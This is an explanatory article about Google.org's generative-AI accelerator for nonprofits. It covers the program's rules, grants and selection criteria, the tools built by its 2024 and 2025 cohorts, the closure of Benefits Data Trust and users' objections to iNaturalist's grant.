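# The Google.org Accelerator: Generative AI

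## What the accelerator is and how it works

The Google.org Accelerator: Generative AI is a six-month program in which Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gives nonprofits and similar organizations money, engineering advice, training and computing credits to build tools with generative AI. Google.org started it in March 2024 with 21 organizations and more than $20 million. In 2025, 20 more organizations shared $30 million, and in 2026 Google.org used the same format for projects in government and science.

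Google.org makes grants and lends Google employees to outside organizations. It dates to 2004, when Google's founders promised to devote employee time and about 1% of the company's equity and profits to addressing large social problems. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) reports that Google.org and Google's employees have since given nearly $6 billion in funding, and that the company has donated products worth another $18 billion, including free search advertising. Its causes ranged from criminal justice to climate until Maggie Johnson, who took charge in February 2024, narrowed them to three areas where AI looked useful. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024), Johnson described the change as an effort to focus the giving and "align it with what's important for the company."

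Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, speech or code in response to a request. Many of the funded projects use a large language model, which reads and writes text, such as Google's Gemini. An accelerator is a fixed-length program that gives a group of organizations, called a cohort, money, training and advice to develop a product. The format is familiar from startups, and Google also runs accelerators for them and for software developers.

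### The stated reason

Google.org announced the program on 28 March 2024 and pointed to a gap between nonprofits' interest in generative AI and their use of it. *21 nonprofits join our first generative AI accelerator* (Lewin, 2024) reports that four in five nonprofits thought the technology might apply to their work, yet nearly half said they were not using it. They cited a lack of tools, awareness, training and funding, which are roughly the things the accelerator provides.

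The figures come from a Google survey of members of Google for Nonprofits, its program of free and discounted products. The survey covered 4,600 organizations in 65 countries according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Than Half of Nonprofits Use A.I., Google.org Survey Finds* (2024), and "more than 4,000" according to Google's *3 insights from nonprofits about generative AI*. *Nonprofits Worldwide Are Slow to Adopt Generative AI*, a summary by LeadingAge, an American association of nonprofits that care for older people, gives more detailed results. In it, 81% of respondents saw a possible use for generative AI. Respondents named as obstacles unfamiliarity (64%), choosing and setting up tools (62%), funding (51%) and training (50%).

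Both headlines are fair, though they give opposite impressions of the same survey. More than half of the organizations had at least some employees who used generative AI daily, and about two in five did not use it at all. Every respondent had already signed up for Google's products, so the survey is a poor guide to nonprofits in general, and those outside the scheme may well have been further behind. "May be applicable" is also a low bar, and only a quarter of the respondents had concrete ideas for using the technology. The survey is therefore better evidence of curiosity than of demand for any particular tool.

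*An open call for the next Google.org Accelerator* (Johnson, 2025) cited the same figures again when Google.org opened the second round. Google published newer figures in *Putting AI to Work for Your Mission* in July 2026, for which the research firm Qualtrics surveyed 6,461 people at nonprofits. Of these, 86% thought AI could make their own work more effective, and on average 49% of an organization used AI regularly. Funding was now the most common obstacle, at 57%, compared with 43% for unfamiliarity. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the drop in unfamiliarity from 64% to 43% is only a rough sign that awareness has spread.

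### Who could apply

Google.org chose the first cohort without an open call. In September 2024, Google announced that the second round would have one, and applications ran from 7 January to 10 February 2025. The rules for that round are the most detailed Google has published for the general program.

According to the *Google.org Accelerator* FAQ (2025), nonprofits, universities, research institutions, civic bodies and for-profit social enterprises could apply, but individuals could not. Projects needed an explicit social purpose in one of Google.org's three areas: knowledge, skills and learning; scientific advancement; and resilient communities, which included crisis response and online safety. The application, interviews and program were all in English, and Google required at least one fluent speaker on each project team. Partners could apply together, but one had to be the applicant of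 record and receive all the money, which it could then pass on.

The *Google.org Accelerator* terms (2025) let Google decide, at its sole discretion, how many applicants to fund, which ones, and how much to grant each. They barred organizations and projects in several countries and territories, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, and ruled out religious instruction. Applicants gave up any claim that their ideas were confidential and accepted that Google might be working on similar ones. For a small organization with one good idea, that is a real drawback of applying, even if it receives no grant.

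### The six months

Each organization gets two part-time Google employees, whom Google calls "the Squad." An AI coach gives free technical advice, and a project success manager helps work out what the organization needs and where to find it. Google also arranges online training on each stage of building a generative AI product, and one-to-one sessions with mentors on particular problems. Organizations that meet certain conditions can also get optional cloud credits, which are prepaid use of Google's computing services, including Gemini and Vertex AI, a platform for building and running AI models. The terms required each applicant to warrant that it had not agreed to do business with Google as a condition of support.

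In return, Google expected about four hours a week from at least two people, a technical lead and an executive director or other decision maker. That is roughly 100 hours over six months, though the in-person events, which lasted two or three full days each, made some weeks much heavier. These hours cover attendance but not building the tool. The organization's own staff or contractors do that, since a part-time coach can advise but can hardly write the software. Google therefore asked applicants whether they had a full technical team, part of one or none, and those with none had to explain how they would find a technical lead in time.

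The timetable ran as follows:

- **Month 1:** the organizations meet their Squads, then gather in person for the kickoff.
- **Months 2 to 6:** workshops, networking and mentor sessions, all online.
- **Month 3:** an online check-in, where each team shows its progress.
- **Month 6:** graduation and Demo Day, in person, where the teams present working prototypes.

The kickoff took place in London in June 2025. One Degree, an American nonprofit that connects families with social services, took part and published an account, *Inside Google.org's Gen AI Accelerator* (2025). It describes 20 teams, a long list of mentors, and two Google "squad leads" for One Degree's project. One Degree arrived planning modest improvements to an existing chatbot and left with a more ambitious plan.

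The accelerator already offered much of this package in 2024. Lewin listed the six-month length, funding, training, workshops, mentors and AI coach, and Google's *AI for Social Good*, an ebook about the first cohort, adds the cloud credits. That cohort graduated at a Google.org summit in Sunnyvale, California, in September 2024. The success manager, the four hours a week and the detailed spending rules appear in the 2025 documents but not in Lewin's post.

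In 2024, three of the 21 organizations in the first cohort (Tarjimly, Benefits Data Trust and mRelief) were to have Google.org Fellowship teams as well as the ordinary support. The Fellowship places a team of Google employees full-time with a nonprofit or public body for up to six months, so Google's engineers do some of the building themselves. Google created it in 2019, after a pilot in which five employees worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. The support Google advertised for the accelerator in 2025 did not include a Fellowship team.

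### The money

Applicants could request amounts from $500,000 to more than $2 million. The program had $30 million for 20 organizations, an average of $1.5 million each. Recipients could spend the money over 30 months, including the six-month program. Google wanted a prototype by month 6 and tangible results within the first year, leaving another 18 months for launch and growth.

The budget had to separate direct costs from indirect ones. Direct costs are project expenses such as salaries, software development, equipment and travel. Indirect costs keep the organization running whether or not the project exists, such as rent on an existing office or the finance department's time. Google's guidance was to keep indirect costs to 10–12% of the total or less, so an organization with higher overhead would have to cover the rest from other funds. Recipients outside the United States might also receive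 less than the full grant, because Google deducted any tax it was legally required to withhold.

The *Google.org Accelerator* application form (2025) includes a sample budget for exactly this sum:

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager, full-time for three years | $150,000 | 15% |
| Early research on language models, including basic safety rules and fail-safes | $100,000 | 10% |
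| Prototype: two developers, two machine-learning engineers, a half-time designer | $400,000 | 40% |
| Datasets, data storage and cleaning, software | $200,000 | 20% |
| Testing with the people the tool should help | $50,000 | 5% |
| Travel | $25,000 | 2.5% |
| Indirect costs | $75,000 | 7.5% |

The sample budget allots $100,000 to two full-time machine-learning engineers for three years, or less than $17,000 per engineer per year, a small fraction of the usual American salary. The two developers would get more, about $42,000 each. The sample also covers three years, although the money has to be spent in two and a half. It is only an illustration, but it suggests that $1 million would not pay for a technical team of this size at an American nonprofit for the whole period. The organization would need other income, cheaper staff abroad or a much smaller team. Free advice and free computing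 are worth the most to an organization in this position.

A sample timeline in the same form gives a sense of the scale Google had in mind. The imaginary grantee builds its prototype in the second half of 2025, tries a soft launch in early 2026 and reaches 5,000 people by the end of that year, with their outcomes up by 30%. The sample lists reach (the number of people who use a tool) separately from outcomes (the changes it makes in their lives). Google asked real applicants to forecast results in numbers for both the short and the long term.

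### How Google chose

Google judged applications on four criteria:

- **Feasibility:** a realistic plan, with the data, models and expertise needed to carry it out responsibly.
- **Impactful use of generative AI:** a critical problem, measurable benefits for the people affected, and generative AI as an integral part of the project.
- **Scalability:** potential to spread to other uses and countries, demand from users, and a way to continue after Google.org's support ends.
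- **Accelerator participation:** commitment to the full six months, and a case for how the program would help to produce a prototype.

Under the second criterion, Google asked each applicant why the project needed generative AI rather than some other technology, preferably with figures, such as a saving of $5 per use. This question helps screen out organizations that want AI for its own sake. But because the accelerator looks for good uses of generative AI rather than the best remedy for a social problem, a nonprofit with a cheaper and simpler solution that didn't use it had little chance, however good the solution was.

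Google also wanted the results to be open to everyone, though its documents differ on how strict this requirement was. The FAQ says Google "will require" recipients to release any intellectual property created or distributed with the funding for free, under a permissive open-source license that lets anyone reuse the work, including commercially. The application form and the terms add the qualifier "to the greatest extent possible," which the FAQ also applies to for-profit applicants. Applicants could answer "no" or "unsure" to a question on the form about contributing open-source software or data, and then explain why in up to 150 words. The softer version probably applied, since the terms describe the agreement that recipients would have to sign. It is also more workable, because a nonprofit whose tool runs on Gemini can publish its own code but not the underlying model.

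The application asked three questions about risk, each with a 100-word limit. Applicants had to explain how they would measure their system's performance and tell success from failure. They also had to name the one or two most significant risks, such as poor data or bad model outputs, and say how they would address them. The third question asked for their responsible development practices, with reference to Google's AI Principles and to laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Applicants who did not yet have the data they needed, or consent to use it, had another 150 words to explain how they would obtain it ethically. The question about how the accelerator's offerings would help the project allowed 350 words, more than the three risk answers combined.

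An applicant can show in a hundred words that it has thought about a danger, but not that its remedy works, especially for a tool that advises immigrants or pregnant women. Google could learn more later, in interviews and during the program. At the London kickoff, One Degree's team practiced weighing harms against benefits and setting thresholds for unacceptable model behavior. The team still left without settled answers on how models handle personal and health data, how much fabrication is tolerable, or when to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

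All of these questions concern the safety of a particular product. The accelerator did not fund research projects, on AI safety or any other subject. In the FAQ, Google told universities that the call was "not an opportunity to support research proposals" and sent them to its separate research programs. Even the science projects had to serve a specific group of people, and the topic "A Safer Internet" was about protecting people from online harm. Google.org funded research on responsible AI outside the accelerator in the same period, including $40 million for academic work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

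## The first cohort, 2024: 21 organizations and what became of their tools

Most of the first cohort built tools that give advice. Some advise students, jobseekers, mothers or immigrants directly, and others help the staff who serve them. Lewin named 19 of the 21 members in the launch announcement. Google's ebook adds the other two: the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian aid organization, and Bayes Impact, which makes software for social services.

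Lewin didn't explain how Google.org had picked the 21 organizations, but it was already funding at least two of them when the program started. U.S. Digital Response (2024), a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, announced $1 million from Google.org on 22 February, five weeks before the launch. Two days earlier, Nava (2024), a company that builds software for public services, had announced that Google.org was helping to fund its joint project with Benefits Data Trust. Google.org therefore seems to have chosen partly from organizations it already knew.

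| Field | Organization | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Beyond 12 | Coach for first-generation college students |
| | EIDU | Tutoring exercises and teaching materials for poorer countries |
| | Quill.org | Feedback on reading and writing exercises |
| Work | CareerVillage | Career coach, including mock interviews |
| | CodePath | Tutoring and mentoring for careers |
| | Opportunity@Work | Data for employers on skilled workers without degrees |
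| | Tabiya | Compass, which helps jobseekers identify their skills |
| Health | IDinsight | Answers to mothers' health questions in South Africa |
| | Jacaranda Health | Health services for mothers, in African languages |
| | Partnership to End Addiction | Training simulations and quality checks for family support |
| Benefits and social services | Bayes Impact | CaseAI, which drafts action plans for caseworkers |
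| | Benefits Data Trust | Assistant for staff who help people claim benefits |
| | mRelief | Help with food-benefit applications |
| | U.S. Digital Response | Translation for unemployment insurance |
| Migration and crises | International Rescue Committee | Chatbots with information for people in crises |
| | Justicia Lab | Guidance for immigrants on legal status |
| | Tarjimly | Translation support for refugees' interpreters |
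| Research and information | Full Fact | Monitoring of health misinformation |
| | World Bank | Search for findings in development research |
| Climate and materials | Climate Policy Radar | Search of climate laws and policies |
| | Materiom | Recipes for compostable materials |

### Studying and finding work

Tabiya, a nonprofit that grew out of the University of Oxford, built Compass for people whose experience rarely appears on a CV, such as street vendors or those who care for relatives. *Exploring Compass* (Benisis and Preta, 2024) describes a system in which one AI agent runs the conversation and hands parts of it to smaller agents. Each smaller agent has its own task and tracks its own progress.

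The conversation has four stages. Compass first explains the process, then collects the basic facts about each job, including unpaid and informal work. Next it asks open questions about what the person did. Finally, it links the answers to a taxonomy, a structured list of occupations and skills, and presents the skills it has identified. Tabiya based the taxonomy on ESCO, the European Union's classification, and added work that official lists tend to leave out. Using the taxonomy limits what the language model can invent but doesn't show whether the person has a skill.

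A newer part of Compass recommends jobs. Baier and Meyer (2025), in *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Guidance, and Personalized Matching*, explain the method. They treat the taxonomy as a network in which related skills have links to each other. An algorithm takes many random walks through the network and gives each skill a vector, a long list of numbers, so that skills with similar neighbors get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how close two skills are, with 1 for an exact match. Compass ranks jobs by a simple product:

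ranking score = *U* × *p*

Here *U* measures how well the person's skills cover those the job requires, and *p* is a rough measure of the chance of success. Compass multiplies the two, so a job that fits perfectly but is almost impossible to get ranks low.

In Baier and Meyer's example, a jobseeker applies for a marketing internship. Photography is among both the jobseeker's skills and the internship's requirements, so it scores 1.0, while inexact matches score between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of these are sensible, such as matching meeting deadlines with planning a schedule. The example also seems to match setting up broadcast equipment with creating a campaign schedule because both involve managing time, which an employer might not accept. Compass can show which skills it has matched, so a counselor can spot a poor match.

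It is less clear that a better list of skills leads to a job. Baier and Meyer cite earlier research in which jobseekers who could prove their skills found more work and earned more, but they consider such proof unrealistic on a large scale. Compass relies on what people say about themselves, so it gives employers a clearer description of a jobseeker's skills but doesn't prove them. In Kenya, Baier and Meyer also recorded a worry that AI would make all CVs look alike. Employers might then rely more on personal referrals, which would hurt people with the fewest contacts.

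Two randomized trials should help settle this. *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Personalized Information, and Youth Unemployment in South Africa* (2025), an AEA RCT Registry entry by Baier, Meyer and a colleague, describes the first, in South Africa. The researchers planned to recruit about 4,000 unemployed people aged 18 to 35 on SAYouth.mobi, a national jobs platform. Of these, 2,000 would get Compass, 1,800 would do a control task online, and 200 would pick their skills on a plain form. About three months later, the researchers would compare the groups' interviews, job offers, employment and earnings.

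A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.089 standard deviations, or a rise in employment of about 4 percentage points if 30% of the control group had jobs. The form group is too small to show whether the AI conversation beats a much cheaper form, unless the difference is large. On the same assumptions, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or 9 to 10 percentage points.

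Baier and Meyer expected first results in late January 2026, but in July the AEA RCT Registry (2026) still listed the trial as ongoing, with a control group of 2,000 and a new end date of 30 November.

The second trial compares Compass with human mentors. Baier (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, divides about 4,000 jobseekers into four equal groups, which get Compass, a human mentor, both or neither. The mentors come from the same coastal communities as the jobseekers and offer up to six half-hour sessions. Half of those with Compass get only a recommendation, and the other half also have a conversation meant to help them act on it. The trial measures employment, earnings and the fit between person and job six to nine months later, and runs until July 2027. Baier also plans to compare Compass and the mentors at equal cost. Compass could help each person less than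 a mentor does and still do more good for the same money.

Tabiya is tied to both trials through its chief executive, Christian Meyer. He is an investigator in the South African trial, and J-PAL's *Learning to Recommend*, a project page from a research network that runs trials of antipoverty programs, also lists him alongside Baier for the Kenyan one. Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) records that Baier rewrote the Kenyan trial's main outcomes in August 2026, while participants were still using Compass. The change came months before the final survey, so it is a smaller problem than one made after seeing the results. Neither trial appears to have published results by early December 2026.

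Beyond 12 built its AI college coach on Gemini, using its own coaching curriculum and more than ten years of exchanges between students and human coaches. Students can reach it by text message, phone app or website, which should free human coaches for harder cases. Google's ebook reports that 85% of students who work with a Beyond 12 coach for four years have graduated or are still enrolled by their sixth year. That figure is for human coaching, not the AI, and it overstates the coaches' success because students who drop out early are unlikely to complete four years of coaching. Quill.org's more narrowly focused tool gives students immediate feedback on an exercise and is meant to save teachers hours of marking.

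### Health and crisis information

IDinsight uses generative AI to answer health questions from pregnant women and new mothers in South Africa, and Jacaranda Health uses language technology trained in African languages to serve mothers in underserved areas. Lewin described IDinsight's answers as "prompt and accurate" but did not explain who or what checks them before women act on them. A wrong answer about a pregnancy can cause serious harm.

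Other members put more people or checks between the model and the person at risk. Partnership to End Addiction used AI to train the people who support families and to check the quality of their work. The International Rescue Committee's chatbots draw on articles that its information service, Signpost, has already written, and the organization sets "good practices" criteria for their replies. Justicia Lab's assistant extracts the important details from a photograph of an official letter in English, suggests next steps, sends reminders of deadlines, and can put the person in touch with a legal adviser. An immigrant who gets a wrong answer can therefore still reach someone able to correct it, but only if the immigrant or the software recognizes that the case needs a lawyer.

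### Public benefits

mRelief helps Americans apply for SNAP, the federal food benefit once known as food stamps. By Google's account, an application can involve 17 pages, a 90-minute phone call and ten documents. mRelief's assistant explains the eligibility rules by text message and helps with the form. It also lets mRelief follow up with applicants within minutes of starting, where this used to take a day. Google called a pilot in one state successful without giving a number of completed applications or a comparison group, so the only measured gain is in speed.

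U.S. Digital Response worked on translating unemployment insurance materials into Spanish. Illinois had already loaded the organization's English–Spanish glossary into its website translation software. A glossary gives the software one agreed translation for each official term, which makes it less likely to confuse applicants by using several. U.S. Digital Response also announced that it would host Google.org Fellows for six months starting in spring 2024, but Lewin did not include it among the three members that were to have full-time teams. Either the plan changed or Google.org counted that placement separately.

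Benefits Data Trust took the most cautious approach of the three. Its assistant was for caseworkers and call-center staff, who would read an answer before passing it on. The joint project with Nava, which had $3 million from the Gates Foundation and Google.org, also focused on staff, specifically those who help families with children up to age five claim food benefits, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and childcare support. Nava wanted to study the tool's accuracy with these workers before offering it to families.

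### The closure of Benefits Data Trust

Benefits Data Trust, a Philadelphia nonprofit founded in 2005, ran call centers where staff helped people apply for benefits, and it had brought in more than $10 billion for them. On 11 June 2024, less than three months after the accelerator started, its board removed the chief executive, Trooper Sanders. Later that month the board voted unanimously to close the organization.

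Benefits Data Trust's finances had looked sound. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust is leaving employees and supporters in the dark*, the organization ended 2023 with $12 million in unrestricted reserves and expected to break even in 2024 on revenue of $32 million. Two years earlier, it had received an unconditional $20 million from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. WHYY's *Philly’s Benefits Data Trust shutters after 20 years* reports a surplus of $11 million for the 2022 fiscal year but only $21,344 for the year before, so the large surplus probably came from the Scott grant.

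In a closing statement, Benefits Data Trust's founder, Warren Kantor, said that government contracts had never covered the full cost of the service and that donations had filled the gap. Donations surged during the pandemic and then fell back. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust failed to find a partner* reports that the organization was heading for a loss of $9.8 million in 2023, and that the cash crisis came when some grants arrived late. Kantor denied any fraud or misuse of funds. After weeks of talks, no other organization would take over the work, and Benefits Data Trust closed on 24 August, eliminating 273 jobs.

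AI may have added to the strain on Benefits Data Trust, but there is little evidence that it caused the collapse. Call centers were expensive, and the organization had spent heavily on digital tools that were supposed to be cheaper. Mike Pearson, a former call-center manager, told WHYY that much engineering time had gone into chatbots and eligibility screeners of limited use. Kantor mentioned grants for technology "including AI" but gave no amounts. The accelerator's grants averaged about $1 million, roughly 3% of the revenue that Benefits Data Trust expected that year, so Google.org's money probably made little difference. Google.org had also promised Fellows who could help build a product, but their help would not have covered the wages of the call-center staff who were meant to use it.

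It is unclear what happened to the AI work. Kantor wrote that the organization was working with the Pennsylvania attorney general's office to preserve its technology and other assets, but he did not name a recipient. Bull argued in *What a non-profit shutting down tells us about AI* that the greater loss might be the data. Records of what callers asked, what staff answered and whether the caller then received a benefit are what a developer needs to build and test such an assistant. They also contain sensitive details about poor families, which makes them hard to hand over. Nava joined the accelerator's second cohort with its own tool for caseworkers.

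### Thirty million people

On 4 September, eleven days after the closure, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that a cohort of 21 nonprofits had graduated at Google.org's summit, though at most 20 were still operating. The graduation date is also uncertain. *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator* (Carter, 2025), from 9 June 2025, dates the graduation to seven months earlier, which points to November. A six-month program announced on 28 March could hardly have finished by early September, so the summit may have been a celebration held before the program formally ended.

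In January 2025 Johnson wrote that the cohort aimed to serve more than 30 million people with its tools by 2028, an average of about 1.4 million for each organization. Johnson did not explain how Google.org had arrived at the total, which is hard to reconcile with the members' own goals. The International Rescue Committee alone hoped to reach half of all forcibly displaced people within five years. Well over 100 million people are displaced worldwide, so half would be more than 50 million.

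The one result Carter gave from the first cohort was that Tabiya had used Compass to serve over 8,000 jobseekers, twice as fast as before and at a quarter of the cost. That is less than 0.03% of 30 million, though it would be unfair to judge 21 organizations by one young tool. The savings are harder to interpret, because Carter did not say who had measured them or whether the comparison was with human counselors, an earlier version of the service or an estimate. Tabiya's stated goal was to double the number of jobseekers each counselor could reach, and halving the time per person would do that if counselors' time were the only limit. The savings are only worthwhile if the cheaper conversations help people about as much as the ones they replace, which the Kenyan trial will test.

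The ebook gives similar figures for other members. The World Bank's tool finds answers 90% faster, CaseAI saves caseworkers an average of 25 hours a week, and Opportunity@Work increased its stock of suitable job listings a thousandfold by using AI to label them. Google cites no studies for these figures, and the ebook ends by inviting readers to book a consultation with Google's sales team. The ebook also credits Bayes Impact with 500,000 users in France, but they used Bob, a separate employment advice tool, rather than CaseAI, which Bayes Impact built in the accelerator.

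The number of people served can also be much larger than the number who benefit. Before it closed, Benefits Data Trust had a contract with Chesapeake College in Maryland to help students claim benefits through its older phone service. It emailed nearly 600 students and texted about 300, WHYY reports. About 27 of them called, and seven applications were filed.

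## The second cohort, 2025: 20 organizations and the iNaturalist dispute

The open call of early 2025 drew more than 3,000 applicants, according to One Degree (2025). By that count, Google.org accepted fewer than one in 150. Carter announced the 20 organizations selected on 9 June.

Besides conventional nonprofits, the cohort included two universities, Aga Khan University and the Technical University of Munich, and Nava, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social mission). Google.org had already helped fund Nava's joint project with Benefits Data Trust.

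Google sorted the 20 by its three focus areas, two of which it had renamed since the call:

| Focus area | Organization | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, skills and learning | Children's Health Council | Advice for teachers on students' mental health and learning needs |
| | Darsel | Mathematics tutor |
| | Day of AI Australia | Lessons about AI for schools |
| | Lit | Reading lessons with speech recognition for children |
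| | Paritii | Student support and administration for colleges |
| | Signvrse | Sign language avatars that work offline |
| | SkillUp Coalition | Career training and debt relief, with three partners |
| Scientific progress | Aga Khan University | Decision support for Kenyan doctors |
| | ARMMAN | Training and advice for Indian nurse-midwives |
| | CETA Global | Role-play training for mental health workers |
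| | Earth Genome | Detection of environmental threats in satellite images |
| | iNaturalist | Explanations of how to identify species |
| | Phare Bio | Design of new antibiotics |
| | Technical University of Munich | Cancer guidelines for patients and doctors |
| | Visilant | Eye screening in India |
| Stronger communities | 3iS | Information for crisis response |
| | Lenny Learning | Mental health lessons for schools |
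| | Nava | Assistant that fills in benefit applications |
| | One Degree | Search and enrollment for social services |
| | Red de Innovación Local | Advice for city officials in Latin America |

The areas are loose categories. Five of the eight science projects are health care tools, and two organizations that help schools with mental health are in different areas. At least twelve of the tools are wholly or partly for professionals, such as midwives, teachers and caseworkers, who can reject a bad answer before anyone acts on it, though how good a safeguard this is depends on the tool.

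### Nava's form-filling assistant

Nava (2025) received $1.5 million to build AI agents that complete benefit applications under a caseworker's supervision. In these agents, a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. According to Nava's *Form-Filling Assistant*, American families left $228 billion in benefits from seven large programs unclaimed in 2022. Existing AI tools helped people find out what they qualified for but not fill in the forms, which takes the most time.

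Nava published the code with a guide, Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant*, that explains how the tool works. The caseworker types a request into a chat window. The agent looks up the client's details in a database, opens a web browser on a remote server and goes to the benefit website. It controls the browser with commands such as "click" and "fill," and uses snapshots of the page to decide what to do next. The caseworker can watch the browser live, and the system records each session for later audits.

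Anyone can reuse the code under a permissive license, as Google wanted. The grant evidently didn't require Nava to use Google's models, because the guide lists OpenAI as the primary model provider. The software also works with models from Anthropic and xAI, and with models available through Google's Vertex AI.

A caseworker reviews each application, corrects it, adds anything missing and submits it. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes two features that help. The assistant flags the fields it has filled and explains why it used that data. It also scans the form before it starts and lists what is missing, so the client can begin looking for documents such as a medical record right away.

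Another change may make mistakes harder to catch. Staff found the running display of the agent's work distracting while they talked with clients, so Nava now hides it unless the caseworker opens it. Caseworkers who leave it closed have to rely on the final review, and with dozens of cases a week they may approve a form because it looks complete. If the assistant has filled nearly every field, the flags don't help them decide where to look first. Errors are also becoming more expensive, because new federal rules will tie a state's share of SNAP costs to its payment error rate.

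Nava had a prototype ready for usability sessions in late 2025. From February to June 2026, it ran a pilot with the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California, whose staff used the tool with real families. Nava Labs reports 20 testers, while Route Fifty reported about a dozen in March. One caseworker said the tool left more time for conversation with clients. Nava scheduled a presentation of the results for 27 August (Nava, 2026). A pilot of this size can show whether the tool is practical. To find out whether more families receive benefits, Nava would have to compare caseworkers who use the tool with those who fill in forms by hand, and follow the applications until the agencies decide on them.

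### Tools for doctors, students and chemists

Kenya has just over 10,000 doctors for more than 52 million people, or about one for every 5,000. Aga Khan University built a tool called Afya Gemma to help make up for the shortage. TechMoran's *Afya Gemma Using AI to Enhance Clinical Decision-Making in Kenya* (2025) describes a platform that draws on anonymized records from Kenyan patients and lets clinicians ask questions in ordinary language. It is meant to give advice based on local treatment guidelines, in English and Swahili.

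The clinician decides whether to follow the advice. This safeguard is probably weakest for health workers far from any specialist, who benefit most from the tool but may not recognize a wrong answer.

Aga Khan University does not appear to have published pilot results, but a trial of a different tool in Kenya gives some idea of what to expect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the trial, conducted in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, to use electronic medical records with or without help from a language model. The officers saw 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

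The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and led to better decisions and notes, but made no significant difference to how patients fared. Many common illnesses clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so the trial may have missed a benefit to sicker patients or over a longer period. Still, it shows that seemingly better decisions don't always make patients healthier, so Afya Gemma would need a similar trial.

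Darsel's mathematics tutor adapts to each student's needs. Doss (2025), in *The Google.org Accelerator*, reports that Darsel was working with the education ministry of Lagos State, Nigeria, to teach over 15,000 Grade 9 students, and that the tutor had given five million personalized answers. If all of the answers went to these students, they received more than 300 each on average. Doss published the figures one day after Google announced the cohort, so they can't be results of the accelerator. Doss also wrote that the tutor was improving learning rates but gave no test scores.

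No teacher could read five million answers before the students did. Darsel could ask teachers to approve the material in advance or check a sample of conversations afterwards, but neither Carter nor Doss explained what it does. Software can check whether the final answer to an equation is right, but checking whether an explanation will make sense to a confused student is much harder to automate.

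Phare Bio works on antibiotics for drug-resistant infections. Carter described its platform as open-source software that lets researchers around the world quickly design and test new antibiotics. In AI drug design generally, one model proposes molecules, and others predict whether each would kill the bacteria, harm human cells or be too difficult to make. Chemists then make the most promising candidates and test them in the laboratory. Any that work must still pass animal studies and clinical trials before doctors can prescribe them. This process takes years, but it makes a bad prediction by an antibiotic model much less likely to harm a patient than a bad answer from a medical chatbot.

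Two Indian projects also put a health worker between the AI and the patient. Google's *Leading the change* reports that ARMMAN had an assistant for nurse-midwives who handle high-risk pregnancies and planned to extend it to several states. Visilant was working with two large eye hospitals on a tool that analyzes images and information collected by health workers.

### Demo Day

The cohort presented its work at Google's headquarters in the second week of December 2025. One Degree showed two tools. The first lets people ask for help in their own words and matches them with services from human-verified listings, so it should be less likely to send a family to a food bank that doesn't exist. The second turns paper and PDF forms into online ones and fills in the information it already has, much as Nava's assistant does on benefit websites.

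One Degree, a grantee, thanked Google for pushing it to build better tools. It called the accelerator a two-year program, perhaps because recipients have 30 months to spend their grants.

After the opening week in London, One Degree had been more specific about what it learned. A Google engineer there compared generative AI to a green banana that will soon ripen, meaning that if a model can't do something today, it may be worth trying again in a few weeks. The team also learned to build in small experiments, changing a prompt or a model and testing the result, instead of completing a whole system first. One Degree also acknowledged the limits of this work, describing the bureaucracy and inequity that keep people from getting help as "policy problems, not tech glitches."

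### The iNaturalist grant

iNaturalist is an American nonprofit that runs a website and app where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi and help each other identify them. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* puts its users at more than 3.7 million, of whom some 430,000 identify species for others. The site already had an AI feature, called computer vision, that suggests a species from a photograph but gives no reasons. Once users have agreed on a species, the observation counts as "research grade" and scientists can use it.

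On 10 June 2025, iNaturalist announced that it had received $1.5 million from the accelerator. It planned to use generative AI to turn users' written remarks into explanations of why a photograph shows a given species and how to tell it from similar ones. Experienced users often explain their identifications in such remarks, noting, for example, that a viceroy butterfly has a band on its hindwing that a monarch lacks. iNaturalist had suggested an earlier version of the idea in June 2024 and now aimed to have a working demonstration by the end of 2025.

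Users objected immediately, and some said they would delete their accounts. One forum thread, iNaturalist's *What is this*, ran to more than 800 replies.

Many of the objections were environmental. Generative AI uses a lot of energy and water, and mining the metals for its hardware destroys habitats, which mattered a great deal to people who record wildlife in their free time. One user in *What is this* replied that nobody really knew how large the impact was and that it was probably smaller than most people thought. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A short summary for each species needs little energy, and at least one critic later accepted that single requests have a negligible effect but still objected to supporting an industry whose total use is large.

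Others worried about accuracy. Language models can produce fluent but false text, and a beginner on iNaturalist who learned the wrong feature from it might confirm other people's mistaken identifications, which could then become research-grade data. A reader of the biologist PZ Myers's blog described a similar loop in the site's existing computer vision: users learn a species from its suggestions, then confirm wrong ones, which reinforces the software's errors. This risk is a reason both to be careful with AI on the site and to give users better explanations.

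Users also worried about the experts, most of whom were volunteers. They feared that confident AI text would devalue taxonomists' work, and one volunteer said that hearing about ever better AI made them less motivated to identify organisms. Many users had for years wanted pages written by knowledgeable users and thought that iNaturalist should build those instead. Another user in *What is this* was disappointed that iNaturalist had not consulted its community or donors first.

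The last complaint was about Google. In *Keep your AI slop out of my scientific tools!*, Myers argued that the grant would give Google another large database to plunder and bring naturalists nothing, since identification on the site was already "near perfect." That overstates the site's accuracy, since specialists who checked lichen records in Portugal and Italy agreed with fewer than half of users' species identifications.

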